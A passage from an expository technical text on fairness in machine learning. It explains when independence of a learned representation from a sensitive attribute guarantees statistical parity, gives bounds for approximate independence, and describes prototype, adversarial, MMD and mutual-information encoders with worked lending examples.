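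Raw features can have a similar effect. In the earlier town example, three quarters of group A live in the north and three quarters of group B in the south. Suppose the bureau marks half of each group in each district "upper". A bank that approves all northerners marked "upper" and no one else approves 37.5% of A and 12.5% of B.

Group-specific thresholds also break neutrality, even if the scoring model never sees S. With the original marks (30% high, 50% middle and 20% low), a bank that requires at least "middle" from group A but "high" from group B approves 80% of A and 30% of B. Parikh and colleagues therefore require that neither the classifier nor the threshold use the sensitive attribute. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to reach parity from raw data, but on an independent Z they destroy the parity the encoder created. A bank can make this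 mistake without recording anyone's group, for example by letting branches that serve different neighbourhoods set their own cut-offs.

### Joining two data releases

More surprisingly, parity can fail when a bank combines two representations that are each independent of S. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, written 0 or 1. Suppose a person belongs to group A if the results match and to group B if they differ, so that group membership is the exclusive-or of Z₁ and Z₂.

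| Z₁ | Z₂ | Group | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | B | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | B | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | A | 25% |

Among people with Z₁ = 0, half belong to A and half to B, and the same is true of people with Z₁ = 1. So Z₁ is independent of S, and by symmetry so is Z₂. A neutral model that uses only one of them must satisfy parity. But a bank that buys both can approve exactly the people whose two values match. It would then approve everyone in A and no one in B, for a parity gap of 1, the largest possible.

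Cryptographers use this arrangement to hide messages. In a one-time pad, one file contains random digits and another contains the message combined with those digits, and neither file alone reveals anything about the message. Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund note that the fairness condition that a representation contain no information about S is the same as perfect secrecy, with S as the secret.

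Checking extra data for a correlation with S is not enough. In the example, Z₂ is uncorrelated with S, but combining it with Z₁ reveals everyone's group. So a regulator who approves two credit bureaus' encoders separately has not established that a bank may use both together.

There is one case in which separate approval is enough. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent of each other within each group, then

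P(Z₁ = z₁, Z₂ = z₂ | S = s) = P(Z₁ = z₁ | S = s) · P(Z₂ = z₂ | S = s) = P(Z₁ = z₁) · P(Z₂ = z₂),

so the pair is independent of S. However, two useful encodings of the same person's finances will rarely be independent of each other, since both will reflect things like income. The regulator would normally have to examine the two releases as a single representation.

### People whose records trained the model

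The proof treats h as a fixed rule, but in practice a bank fits h to past labels, which may be strongly correlated with S. Parity still holds for new applicants, even if those labels are badly biased. The bank finishes fitting h before they apply, so h is fixed for them, and their values of Z are still independent of S as long as they come from the same population.

The guarantee may not hold for the people in the training data. As an extreme case, suppose Z is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to anything about the person. The bank fits a model that gives each applicant the label of the training applicant with the closest number. When the bank runs the model on the 1,000 training applicants, each one's closest match is their own record, so the model returns their own labels and approves 60% of A and 40% of B. A new applicant instead gets another person's label. The model approves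 about 52% of new applicants from either group, because 520 of the 1,000 training applicants would repay.

The proof fails for the training applicants because the model has memorised their labels. For them, the label is an additional input correlated with S, so the model is not neutral. A clustering algorithm that uses only Z has no labels to memorise.

This matters to a bank that applies a model to existing customers whose records helped to train it. *When Can Memorization Improve Fairness?* (Pepin, Igel and Selvan, 2024) derives a formula for the parity gap of a classifier that has memorised some people's labels. In the simplest case, where the memorised people are typical of the population and the model satisfies parity for everyone else, the overall gap is the memorised share multiplied by the difference in base rates. If 30% of the people a bank assesses were in the training data, the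 gap in the loan example would be 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06.

A contractor with a biased model could also misuse the general formula to choose which people to predict perfectly so that the overall gap disappears. The model would then pass a test for statistical parity, but people outside the chosen subset would be as badly off as before.

When Z is not independent of S, the training data can make a model look fairer than it is. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared parity gaps on training and new data using COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They tested ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness during training. For all four, the gap differed noticeably between training and new data, especially with few training examples. Some of the fairness methods made this difference larger,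 in certain cases doubling it.

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, put a limit on this discrepancy. If n people supplied the training data and the groups' population shares are p_A and p_B, the expected difference between the training gap and the population gap is at most

(1/p_A + 1/p_B) · √((κ + ln 2) / 2n).

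Here κ is a cap on the mutual information between the fitted model and the training people's features and group memberships, and the training gap is calculated using the population shares. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, so a model that memorises a lot has a large κ. For a million people in two equal groups and κ = 100, the limit is 0.028. If one group is only 1% of the population, the limit rises to 0.72, which guarantees almost nothing. A model that reveals almost nothing about S can still have a large κ if it has memorised the other features.

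The obvious remedy is to measure parity on people the model has not seen. Even then, the observed gap will seldom be exactly zero, because samples vary. With 600 new applicants from A, 400 from B and a true approval rate of 50% in both, the observed difference has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A gap of that size would therefore be no evidence against the theorem.

### Representations that nobody made independent

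Most encoders are designed to preserve information, not to remove S, so the theorem does not guarantee parity for classifiers that use their output. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) proves that a classifier that makes the best possible use of the data can violate parity even when the label Y is independent of S.

In one interpretation of their counterexample, half of all job applicants trained abroad, and half of each group are skilled. Skilled applicants who trained at home have a certificate in their file, and no one else does. Everyone with a certificate is therefore skilled, as are one third of those without one. The classifier in the proof predicts "skilled" with these probabilities, so it gives that prediction to ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔ of the applicants who trained at home but only ⅓ of those who trained abroad, a gap of ⅓ between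 equally skilled groups.

The problem is that the file contains less information about one group than about the other. Locatello and colleagues caution that this is a worst case, in which there may be no representation that allows predictions to be both good and fair. An encoder given data on where people trained could restore parity by copying the file for one group and tossing a coin for the other, but this would not help an employer find the skilled people who trained abroad.

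They also measured how often ordinary representations lead to unfair predictions. They used seven collections of artificial or controlled images in which properties such as shape, size and colour vary independently, with one property as the label and another as the sensitive attribute. They fitted more than 90,000 downstream models to more than 10,000 representations from encoders trained without labels. They measured unfairness as the total variation distance between the predictions for each value of the sensitive attribute and the predictions overall, averaged over those values. It reached 15–25% on five of the seven collections. For two groups of equal size, the distance between the two groups' predictions would be twice as large.

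The encoders in the study were designed to produce disentangled representations, which store each property in a separate component. Better disentanglement generally went with less unfairness, though the researchers warned that the correlation might differ for other sets of models. This kind of disentanglement makes it easier for a classifier to ignore S, but S is still in the representation. Some later work defines disentanglement more strictly. In *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification* (2023), which concerns text, a representation disentangled from S contains no information about it, so the theorem does apply.

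Locatello and colleagues left open the case where the label and the sensitive attribute are correlated. *CAD-VAE* (2025) addresses it with several data sets, including one of handwritten digits in which 70% of the training images have a colour tied to the digit. Its classifiers receive only the part of the representation that relates to the label, not the whole representation with S in a separate component.

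More recent evidence comes from Parikh and colleagues, who studied five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. In the comparison they report most fully, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate and trained ordinary models. They then used separate models, called probes, to try to recover the sensitive attribute from the representation. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best probes scored between 0.63 and 0.98, and the models' parity gaps ranged from 0.07 to 0.43.

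The probe's score and the parity gap did not rise together. On a task of predicting oedema, a build-up of fluid, from X-rays, the probe recovered patients' sex almost perfectly (0.98), but the parity gap was only 0.15. On a data set about crime in US communities, the probe scored 0.79 and the gap was 0.43. This fits the theory, because dependence between Z and S makes a large gap possible for some rule but does not determine the gap for any particular rule. When Parikh and colleagues trained encoders towards independence, the parity gaps fell to between 0.01 and 0.05, but the best probes still scored between 0.52 and 0.64.

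## What is guaranteed when independence is only approximate?

Encoders trained to remove S usually leave some of it in Z, as Parikh and colleagues found using probes. The guarantee then weakens gradually. If the two groups' distributions of Z are close, every neutral downstream model has a small parity gap, and there are several ways to calculate how small.

### The largest gap that any rule can produce

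Suppose the credit bureau's marks are slightly uneven across the 600 applicants from A and the 400 from B.

| Mark | Group A | Group B | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 240 (40%) | 120 (30%) | +0.10 |
| Middle | 240 (40%) | 136 (34%) | +0.06 |
| Low | 120 (20%) | 144 (36%) | −0.16 |

Let p_A(z) and p_B(z) be the shares of each group with mark z, and let h(z) be the probability that a bank approves someone with that mark. The bank's parity gap is

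|Σ h(z) · [p_A(z) − p_B(z)]|.

The sum is largest when the bank sets h(z) to 1 wherever the difference is positive and to 0 wherever it is negative. Here that means approving everyone marked high or middle, which is 80% of A and 64% of B, a gap of 0.16. Approving only people marked low favours B as much as possible, and the gap is again 0.16 because the differences add up to zero.

The sum of the positive differences equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the absolute differences. So the largest parity gap that any rule based on Z can reach is exactly D_tv(p_A, p_B), even if a bank randomizes its decisions. *FairSHAP* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that covers rules with any approval probability between 0 and 1.

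A bank that is not trying to discriminate often stays well below this maximum. For instance, a bank that approves only people marked high has a gap of 0.10.

*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) proves a converse, that any classifier can be replaced by a representation with two values whose total variation distance is no larger than the classifier's parity gap. A bureau that released only a yes-or-no recommendation with a gap of 0.05 would therefore limit every bank using it to a gap of at most 0.05. Releasing a more detailed score could allow larger gaps.

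### Guessing a person's group

The same limit can be expressed as the difficulty of guessing S. Treat each approval as a guess that the person belongs to A and each refusal as a guess that they belong to B. The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates:

BER = ½ [P(refused | A) + P(approved | B)].

If the bank favours A, its parity gap is

P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 1 − P(refused | A) − P(approved | B) = 1 − 2 BER.

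A large gap therefore corresponds to a low error rate. If BER* is the lowest balanced error rate achievable when guessing S from Z, then every decision based on Z has a gap of at most 1 − 2 BER*. McNamara and colleagues proved this bound and showed that it is tight, meaning that some rule reaches it.

In the example, the best guess is A for people marked high or middle and B for people marked low. This guess is wrong for 20% of group A and 64% of group B, an average error of 0.42. The largest possible gap is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.16, as before.

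Ordinary accuracy in guessing people's group from Z can be misleading. Suppose A has 900 people and B has 100, and Z flags 20% of A and 60% of B. That is 180 people from A and 60 from B, so the most accurate strategy is to guess A for everybody, which is right 90% of the time, as often as without Z. But a bank that approves only flagged people has a parity gap of 0.40. The balanced error rate reveals the problem, because guessing B for flagged people and A for the rest is wrong about 20% of A and 40% of B, an average of 0.30.

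In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo and colleagues rewrite the gap of a yes-or-no decision as |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), with the groups coded as 0 and 1. The worst rule is therefore the one whose decisions have the largest absolute covariance with S.

With more than two groups, small ones need special attention because even weak dependence can shift their approval rates substantially. A group's approval rate differs from the overall rate by the covariance between approval and membership of that group, divided by the group's share of the population. A covariance of 0.001 therefore shifts the approval rate by 0.002 for a group that makes up half the population, but by 0.10 for a group that makes up 1%. *FairSplit* (2026) proves a bound for several groups that accounts for this by combining the Hilbert-Schmidt independence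 criterion, which measures dependence between a model's outputs and S, with the population shares of the two smallest groups.

### Limits based on mutual information

Total variation distance is the right quantity for parity, but it is awkward to use as a training objective for an encoder. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) point out in *Fair Representation* that it gives no direction for improvement when the groups' distributions do not overlap, and that it is hard to estimate from a finite sample. Many researchers limit the mutual information between Z and S instead.

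A decision made from Z contains no more information about S than Z does, by the data processing inequality. Gupta and colleagues observe in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that this alone does not limit the parity gap. A further step is needed to convert information into a difference between rates.

Let p be the distribution of Z in the whole population, and let π_A and π_B be the groups' population shares. The mutual information is

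I(Z; S) = π_A · KL(p_A ‖ p) + π_B · KL(p_B ‖ p).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates this divergence to total variation distance:

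KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2 · D_tv(P, Q)².

If the groups are equal in size, p lies halfway between p_A and p_B. Writing D for D_tv(p_A, p_B), each group is at a distance D/2 from p, so each divergence is at least 2(D/2)² = D²/2. Their average, I(Z; S), is then also at least D²/2, which gives

parity gap ≤ D ≤ √(2 I(Z; S)).

With 0.01 nats of mutual information, the gap is at most √0.02, or about 0.14. The bound scales with the square root of the mutual information, so halving the bound requires reducing the mutual information to a quarter of its value.

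For groups of different sizes, A is at a distance π_B · D from p, and B is at a distance π_A · D. The same steps give

parity gap ≤ √(I(Z; S) / (2 π_A π_B)).

The marks in the example contain roughly 0.016 nats of information about S. With a 60/40 split, the formula gives a limit of 0.18, slightly above the true worst case of 0.16.

Gupta and colleagues proved a more elaborate theorem for general group sizes. If one group has population share π and a decision based on Z has parity gap Δ, then

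I(Z; S) ≥ (1 − π) · f(πΔ) + π · f((1 − π)Δ),

where f(V) is the larger of

ln((2 + V)/(2 − V)) − 2V/(2 + V) and V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288.

The right-hand side of the theorem increases with Δ, so an upper bound on the information also bounds the gap. The V²/2 term alone gives Pinsker's inequality, and the other terms tighten the bound for distributions that are far apart.

The theorem is weaker than it needs to be. In the proof, V is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. The proof bounds the gap by V, but the gap is at most V/2. Replacing Δ with 2Δ on the right-hand side corrects this. The table shows the limits for 0.01 nats.

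| Group sizes | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Limit from the theorem as stated |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 60/40 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 90/10 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 99/1 | 0.71 | None |

The limits are high for small groups because the gap can in fact be large. Suppose B is 1% of the population, and Z flags everyone in B and 37% of A. Z then contains slightly less than 0.01 nats of information about S, yet a bank that approves everyone flagged and no one else has a gap of 0.63 in approval rates. When one group is tiny, there is little uncertainty about S (0.056 nats for a 99/1 split), so a small amount of information can remove much of it.

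An earlier bound by McNamara and colleagues uses the conditional entropy H(S | Z), the average uncertainty about a person's group that remains once Z is known. It equals the initial uncertainty H(S) minus the mutual information. Let H_b(q) be the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability q, and let H_b⁻¹ be its inverse for probabilities up to one half. Then

parity gap ≤ 1 − H_b⁻¹(H(S | Z)) / max(π_A, π_B).

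For equal groups, this is the best possible limit given only the conditional entropy, and it again gives about 0.14 for 0.01 nats. For unequal groups, it stays above zero even when Z is independent of S, whereas the limits based on mutual information fall to zero. With a 60/40 split, for example, independence makes H_b⁻¹ equal 0.4, so the limit is 1 − 0.4/0.6 = ⅓.

All of these limits can be far above the gaps that occur in practice. Luo and colleagues used an example from Gupta and colleagues' graph for Adult, a data set drawn from the US census. A representation with about 0.035 nats of information about S had a parity gap of about 0.15. The theorem guarantees a gap that small only if the information is below 0.0025 nats, a fourteenth of that amount. Luo and colleagues concluded that such bounds are too conservative to be practical.

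Much of that discrepancy comes from the missing factor of two. With the correction, the requirement is about 0.010 nats instead of 0.0025. The comparison also understates the worst case, because 0.15 is the gap of an actual classifier and a hostile bank might produce a larger one.

### Testing with an adversary

Nobody knows the groups' exact distributions of Z, so researchers often train an adversary, a model that tries to guess S from Z. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) imagine a data owner who sells representations to indifferent vendors, who want only accurate predictions, and adversarial vendors, who want to discriminate. If the owner can limit how much an adversarial vendor could discriminate, an indifferent vendor cannot accidentally discriminate more than that.

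They score an adversary by adding the share of A that it identifies correctly to the share of B that it identifies correctly, and subtracting 1. This equals 1 − 2 BER. Take any bank that favours A, and let an adversary guess A for everyone the bank approves and B for everyone it refuses. The adversary's score is

P(approved | A) + P(refused | B) − 1 = P(approved | A) − P(approved | B),

which is the bank's parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as well as this one, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of every bank.

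The guarantee holds only for the best possible adversary, because a weaker adversary's score underestimates the largest possible gap. With the marks in the example, an adversary that has learned only that people marked high tend to belong to A scores 0.40 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.10. A data owner who promised a maximum gap of 0.10 based on that score would be wrong, because a bank that approves people marked high or middle has a gap of 0.16.

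The guarantee also depends on the adversary's input. If the adversary receives only one bank's decisions, its best score is that bank's own gap, which doesn't limit the gap at other banks. Madras and colleagues therefore give their adversary the representation Z itself.

Adversaries trained with cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, have a similar weakness. The lowest average cross-entropy an adversary can reach is H(S | Z), the uncertainty about S that remains when Z is known. An imperfect adversary has a higher error, so estimates based on that error are too high for H(S | Z) and too low for the mutual information I. Putting such an estimate of I into √(2I) does not produce a guarantee. Luo and colleagues reject one estimate of mutual information for this reason, but their own guarantee also assumes an optimal adversary, which they approximate with a trained network.

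### Why a small difference can hide a large ratio

Rules that compare selection rates by their ratio, such as the four-fifths rule, need a different guarantee. Suppose there are 60,000 applicants from A and 40,000 from B, and the bureau marks 600 people in A (1%) and 40 in B (0.1%) as "exceptional" and everyone else as "ordinary". The total variation distance is only 0.009, and the lowest balanced error rate is 0.4955, close to chance. But if a bank approves only exceptional applicants, B's approval rate is one tenth of A's.

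Choosing at random among the exceptional applicants would shrink the gap further and leave the ratio at 0.1. The problem is limited to very selective decisions, because the ratio equals 1 − gap/r, where r is the share of the favoured group that the bank approves. With a gap of at most 0.009, any bank that approves at least 4.5% of the favoured group satisfies the four-fifths rule.

To protect the ratio at every level of selectivity, McNamara and colleagues use the value of Z that points most strongly to the favoured group. If A is favoured, let η be the highest probability of belonging to A at any value of Z. Then

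(approval rate of B) / (approval rate of A) ≥ π_A (1 − η) / (π_B η).

At any value z, the ratio of the groups' shares, p_B(z)/p_A(z), equals π_A · P(B | z) / (π_B · P(A | z)). A bank's overall ratio is a weighted average of these ratios over the values it approves, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In the example, 600 of the 640 exceptional applicants belong to A, so η = 0.9375 and the bound is exactly 0.1. Swapping the groups in this calculation gives the bound for banks that favour B.

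With the earlier marks, a bank that approves only people marked high has a gap of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. If it also approves people marked middle, the gap grows to 0.16, but the ratio rises to 0.64/0.80 = 0.80, which just meets the threshold. To ensure that every bank meets it, the bureau would need to keep A's share of the people at every value of Z between about 54.5% and 65.2%, since a small average difference across values is not enough.

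### Equalized odds and calibration for unknown tasks

A representation that is independent of S guarantees nothing about equalized odds. Suppose the representation Z labels half of each group "upper" and the other half "lower". In group A the upper half would repay and the lower half would default, and in group B the reverse is true. A bank that approves everyone labeled upper satisfies parity exactly, but it approves every member of A who would repay and none of the members of B who would repay.

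Shen and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out such cases even when the data owner does not know what the vendor will predict. They call a representation Z α-fair if the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z is at most α. They call it β-discriminative for a task if the distance between the distributions of Z for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 is at least 1 − β. A small β means Z predicts the label well.

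The guarantee covers seven measures: the parity gap, the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, the average of those two gaps, and three measures of calibration. If α and β are both zero, which is possible only when the groups have equal base rates, all seven measures are zero. Otherwise, each measure is at most C · max(α, β), where the constant C depends on the measure, the group sizes and the base rates.

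For given values of α and β, Shen and colleagues find the exact worst case by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. For the error-rate measures, they prove that they need only consider representations made of three yes-or-no features: the decision, which group is more common at that value of Z, and which label is more common there. The problem then has 32 unknown probabilities, which a computer can handle easily.

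Their experiments compared these limits with the gaps of models trained on the representations. One task was to predict income from census data, with gender as S, and another was to predict an object's shape from images, with its colour as S. In the image data, shape and colour were independent.

| Measure | Income: limit | Income: observed | Shape: limit | Shape: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
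| Parity gap | 0.146 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 1 | 0.038 | 0.336 | 0.007 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.526 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0.008 |

The models were much fairer than the limits required. For income, the limit on the gap in true positive rates is useless because it is no lower than 1, the largest gap possible. The limits also depend on a trained adversary's estimate of α, so they are not strict guarantees.

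No encoder can bring the calibration measures below half the difference in base rates. For income, that minimum is 0.098, and Shen and colleagues observed values between 0.100 and 0.104.

They argue that tasks with a large β matter less, because predictions for them would be inaccurate and rarely used. This argument is weak when one group is small. In the example with the reversed halves, suppose A has 900 members and B has 100. The bank's decisions are then correct for 90% of people, and β is only 0.2. Many banks would use such a model, even though it refuses every member of B who would repay.

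## How do trained encoders remove the sensitive attribute?

Most trained encoders minimise a weighted sum of up to three penalties, which are for information about S that remains in Z, information about X that Z has lost, and errors in predicting a label Y from Z. An encoder that gives everyone the same Z would minimise the first penalty but be useless. The main methods differ in how they measure the information about S that remains in Z.

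### Prototypes

In the 2013 encoder of Zemel and colleagues, each of the K prototypes is a point in the same space as the original data. If d_k is the distance from a person's record to prototype k, the probability of assigning the person to that prototype is

M_k = exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j).

A person at distances 1 and 2 from two prototypes gets probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. This is called a soft assignment, because it spreads each person over all the prototypes. The distance is a weighted sum of squared differences between features, and each group has its own weights. Training minimises

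L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y,

where the A's set the importance of each term:

- L_z adds up, over the prototypes, the absolute difference between group A's average M_k and group B's. It pushes the encoder towards parity.
- L_x is the squared error in rebuilding each person's record as Σ_k M_k·v_k, where v_k is the position of prototype k. It keeps Z informative about X.
- L_y is the cross-entropy error of the prediction ŷ = Σ_k M_k·w_k, where w_k is a number between 0 and 1 attached to prototype k. It keeps Z useful for predicting Y.

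The computer calculates the soft assignments and the loss, adjusts the prototypes, the w_k and the feature weights to reduce the loss, and repeats. Zemel and colleagues did this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. They fixed the loss weight A_x at 0.01, tried several values for the other two loss weights, and chose among the results using data from people held out from training.

One of their tests used Adult, the census data set, with income above $50,000 as the label and sex as S. On new people, the average probability of any prototype differed between the sexes by at most 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the encoder had essentially removed S. But this figure is for a single prototype, and small differences can add up. With 50 prototypes, for example, the total variation distance could be as high as 50 × 0.0027 / 2, or about 0.07.

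They also tested whether the representation worked for a second task. They removed age from the Adult records, trained the encoder with sex as S and income as Y, and fitted a linear model to predict age from the soft assignments. Compared with a linear model fitted to the original features, its accuracy was less than 7% lower and its parity gap was more than 97% smaller.

If both groups have the same average M_k for every prototype, they also have the same average of any weighted sum Σ_k M_k·w_k, which is what a linear model computes. A bank that approves each person with a probability equal to such a sum therefore satisfies parity. Other rules may not, because groups with equal averages can have different distributions. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) describes how information can leak in this way. The following table gives a simple case with two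 prototypes.

| Applicants | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Half of group A | 1 | 0 |
| The other half of group A | 0 | 1 |
| All of group B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both groups have averages of 0.5 and 0.5, so L_z is zero. But a bank that approves everyone with M₁ above 0.6 would approve half of group A and nobody in group B. Even a linear score can therefore violate statistical parity once a bank applies a cut-off to it.

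The data owner could avoid this by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the probabilities M_k, and releasing only the result. In the example, half of each group would then have each prototype, and Z would be independent of S. The owner would have to draw only once per person and give every bank the same result. Two separate draws would always agree for members of A but only half the time for members of B, so banks that compared them could learn about people's groups.

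The leak also occurs in practice. Louizos and colleagues trained a prototype encoder on the Adult dataset, and it gave the best combination of accuracy and parity among the methods they compared. However, a random forest, which is a non-linear model, could still recover S from the encoder's output.

### Training against an adversary

An adversary can look for differences that a comparison of averages would miss. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained four neural networks together. The encoder produces Z, a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z, a predictor tries to predict Y, and the adversary tries to guess S. The combined loss is

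L = α·C + β·D + γ·E,

where C is the decoder's squared error, E is the predictor's cross-entropy error, and D is the adversary's cross-entropy error with a minus sign, so that D is high when the adversary guesses well. The encoder, decoder and predictor try to make L as small as possible, while the adversary tries to make it as large as possible. This is a minimax game:

min over encoder, decoder and predictor, max over adversary, of L.

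In principle, each change to the encoder would require training a new adversary to its best performance, which is too slow. Edwards and Storkey instead alternated between small batches of records. On one batch, they held the adversary fixed and adjusted the other three networks slightly to lower L. On the next, they held those three fixed and adjusted the adversary to guess S better. They had no proof that this process converges.

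The encoder and adversary also have to stay well matched. If the adversary is too good, small changes to the encoder barely affect its performance, so the encoder gets little indication of how to improve. If the adversary is too weak, its errors give little information about where S remains in Z. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes helped.

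They compared their adversarial method with the prototype method on Adult and on hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes patients, where the task was to predict readmission and S was whether the patient was white. They trained 100 versions of each method on each of five random splits of the data. For values of t between 0 and 3, they then selected the version with the highest accuracy − t × parity gap. The adversarial method had the higher average score at every t on both data sets, but its advantage on the hospital data was statistically significant only for t up to about 2. The prototype method was sensitive to its starting point and often got stuck during training.

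Madras and colleagues kept this structure but gave the decoder S as well as Z, so Z does not need to contain S for the reconstruction to succeed. They also replaced the adversary's cross-entropy with a version of the balanced error rate, because that rate is directly linked to the parity gap. On Adult, this gave better accuracy than cross-entropy when the parity gap was small. Elsewhere the improvement was uneven, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

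Their transfer experiment used insurance records, and S indicated whether a patient was over 70. They trained an encoder, froze it, and fitted ordinary classifiers on its output to predict ten medical conditions. For seven of the ten, these classifiers had the smallest equalized-odds gap of the five approaches compared. In the reported results, the adversary also received the label because the aim was equalized odds, so the experiment is not direct evidence about parity. A new model trained to recover the age group from Z was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% when the representation came from an ordinary encoder and about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

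Later work tried to make the training more stable. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) dampens the interaction between the encoder and the adversary, and reports that this removes S and reconstructs the data better than earlier methods. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* combines an adversary with a statistical limit on the parity gap.

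### Matching the groups' distributions

Directly measuring the distance between the groups' distributions of Z would remove the need for an adversary. Louizos and colleagues added such a measure to a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress each record and then rebuild it. For each person, the encoder produces the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws Z at random from it.

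Their loss has four parts. The reconstruction error keeps Z informative about X, and the decoder receives S separately, as in Madras and colleagues' later method. A Kullback–Leibler term pulls each person's distribution of Z towards a standard normal distribution, which is the same for both groups. A label term keeps Z useful for predicting Y, but if Y is correlated with S, this can bring information about S back into Z. The last part therefore penalises the remaining difference between the groups' distributions of Z, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

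To calculate MMD, one measures the similarity of two representations z and z′ with a function such as

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²),

which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B.

If the groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, so the terms cancel. With this choice of k, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

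MMD detects the leak in the prototype example, where the difference in averages was zero. With M₁ as the representation and γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.684 within A, 1 within B and 0.779 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.684 + 1 − 2 × 0.779, or about 0.13.

A small MMD does not guarantee a small parity gap. If γ is 0.01 in the same example, MMD² falls to about 0.00002 because the function now barely distinguishes 0, 0.5 and 1. But a bank can still approve everyone with M₁ = 0.5 and nobody else, which gives a parity gap of 1. Madras and colleagues' results show a similar problem in trained encoders. An encoder trained against an adversary given only the final predictions had an MMD of 0.000034, compared with 0.011 for an ordinary encoder. Yet a new model recovered S from either encoder's output with 78.7% accuracy.

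For each small batch of training data, the computer draws the representations, calculates the four parts of the loss, and adjusts all the networks together to reduce it. Comparing every pair of people is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximated MMD by comparing the groups' averages on 500 random cosine functions of Z. They also made predictions from random draws of Z, because the noise helped to hide S.

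Adding the MMD penalty to the autoencoder considerably reduced the parity gap on Adult. The results on a set of health records are less informative because only 15% of the patients went to hospital and the classifiers seemed to predict that nobody would, which satisfies parity trivially.

A clearer result came from photographs of 38 people's faces, with lighting direction as S and the person's identity as Y. A linear model could identify the lighting 96% of the time from the original images, but only 57% from Z. Random guessing among the five directions would be right 20% of the time, so much of the information remained. Accuracy in recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%. Removing S helped here because lighting is unrelated to identity. Fairness problems are usually harder, because S and Y are correlated.

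Distribution matching remains popular because it avoids the minimax game. Ni and Huo (2025) point out in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds* that MMD can be computed directly, without training an adversary at each step. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses characteristic functions, which also determine a distribution completely.

*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends the approach to attributes such as exact age, where too few people may share each value to form groups. It averages a measure of discrepancy over the values of S. Strengthening the penalty reduced the mutual information between Z and S on all the data sets tested, which included social networks. The representations also gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than two methods that regularise the predictor.

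*FairSplit*, from October 2026, divides each embedding into two parts. A kernel penalty reduces dependence on S in the part that the classifier uses and increases it in the other, so that information about S is moved into the other part. The method assigns each dimension to a part by comparing how much the dimension varies within classes and within sensitive groups, so the sizes of the parts do not have to be set in advance. A data owner using this approach would have to release only the part that the classifier uses.

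### Penalising mutual information

An imperfect adversary underestimates the mutual information between Z and S, so Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) looked for an upper bound instead in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*.

Their encoder calculates Z from X and random noise, without using S. Once X is known, S therefore provides no further information about Z, and

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S).

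The first term on the right is everything Z reveals about X. The second is what Z reveals about X to someone who already knows S. To reduce I(Z; S), training should make the first term small and keep the second large. Moyer and colleagues showed that

I(Z; S) ≤ E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z))] − E[log p(x | z, s)] − H(X | S),

where q(z | x) is the distribution from which the encoder draws a person's Z, q(z) is the distribution of Z in the whole population, and p(x | z, s) is a decoder's estimate of the record given Z and S.

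The KL term is large when different people have very different distributions of Z, so it penalizes the encoder for storing information. The decoder term rewards the encoder for storing information that helps rebuild X. Suppose the encoder has room to store either a person's group or whether their income is high. Either one would increase the KL term by the same amount, but the decoder already receives the group as an input, so only storing income improves the reconstruction.

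For an encoder that also has to predict Y, the loss to minimise is

prediction error + (β + λ)·KL term + λ·reconstruction error.

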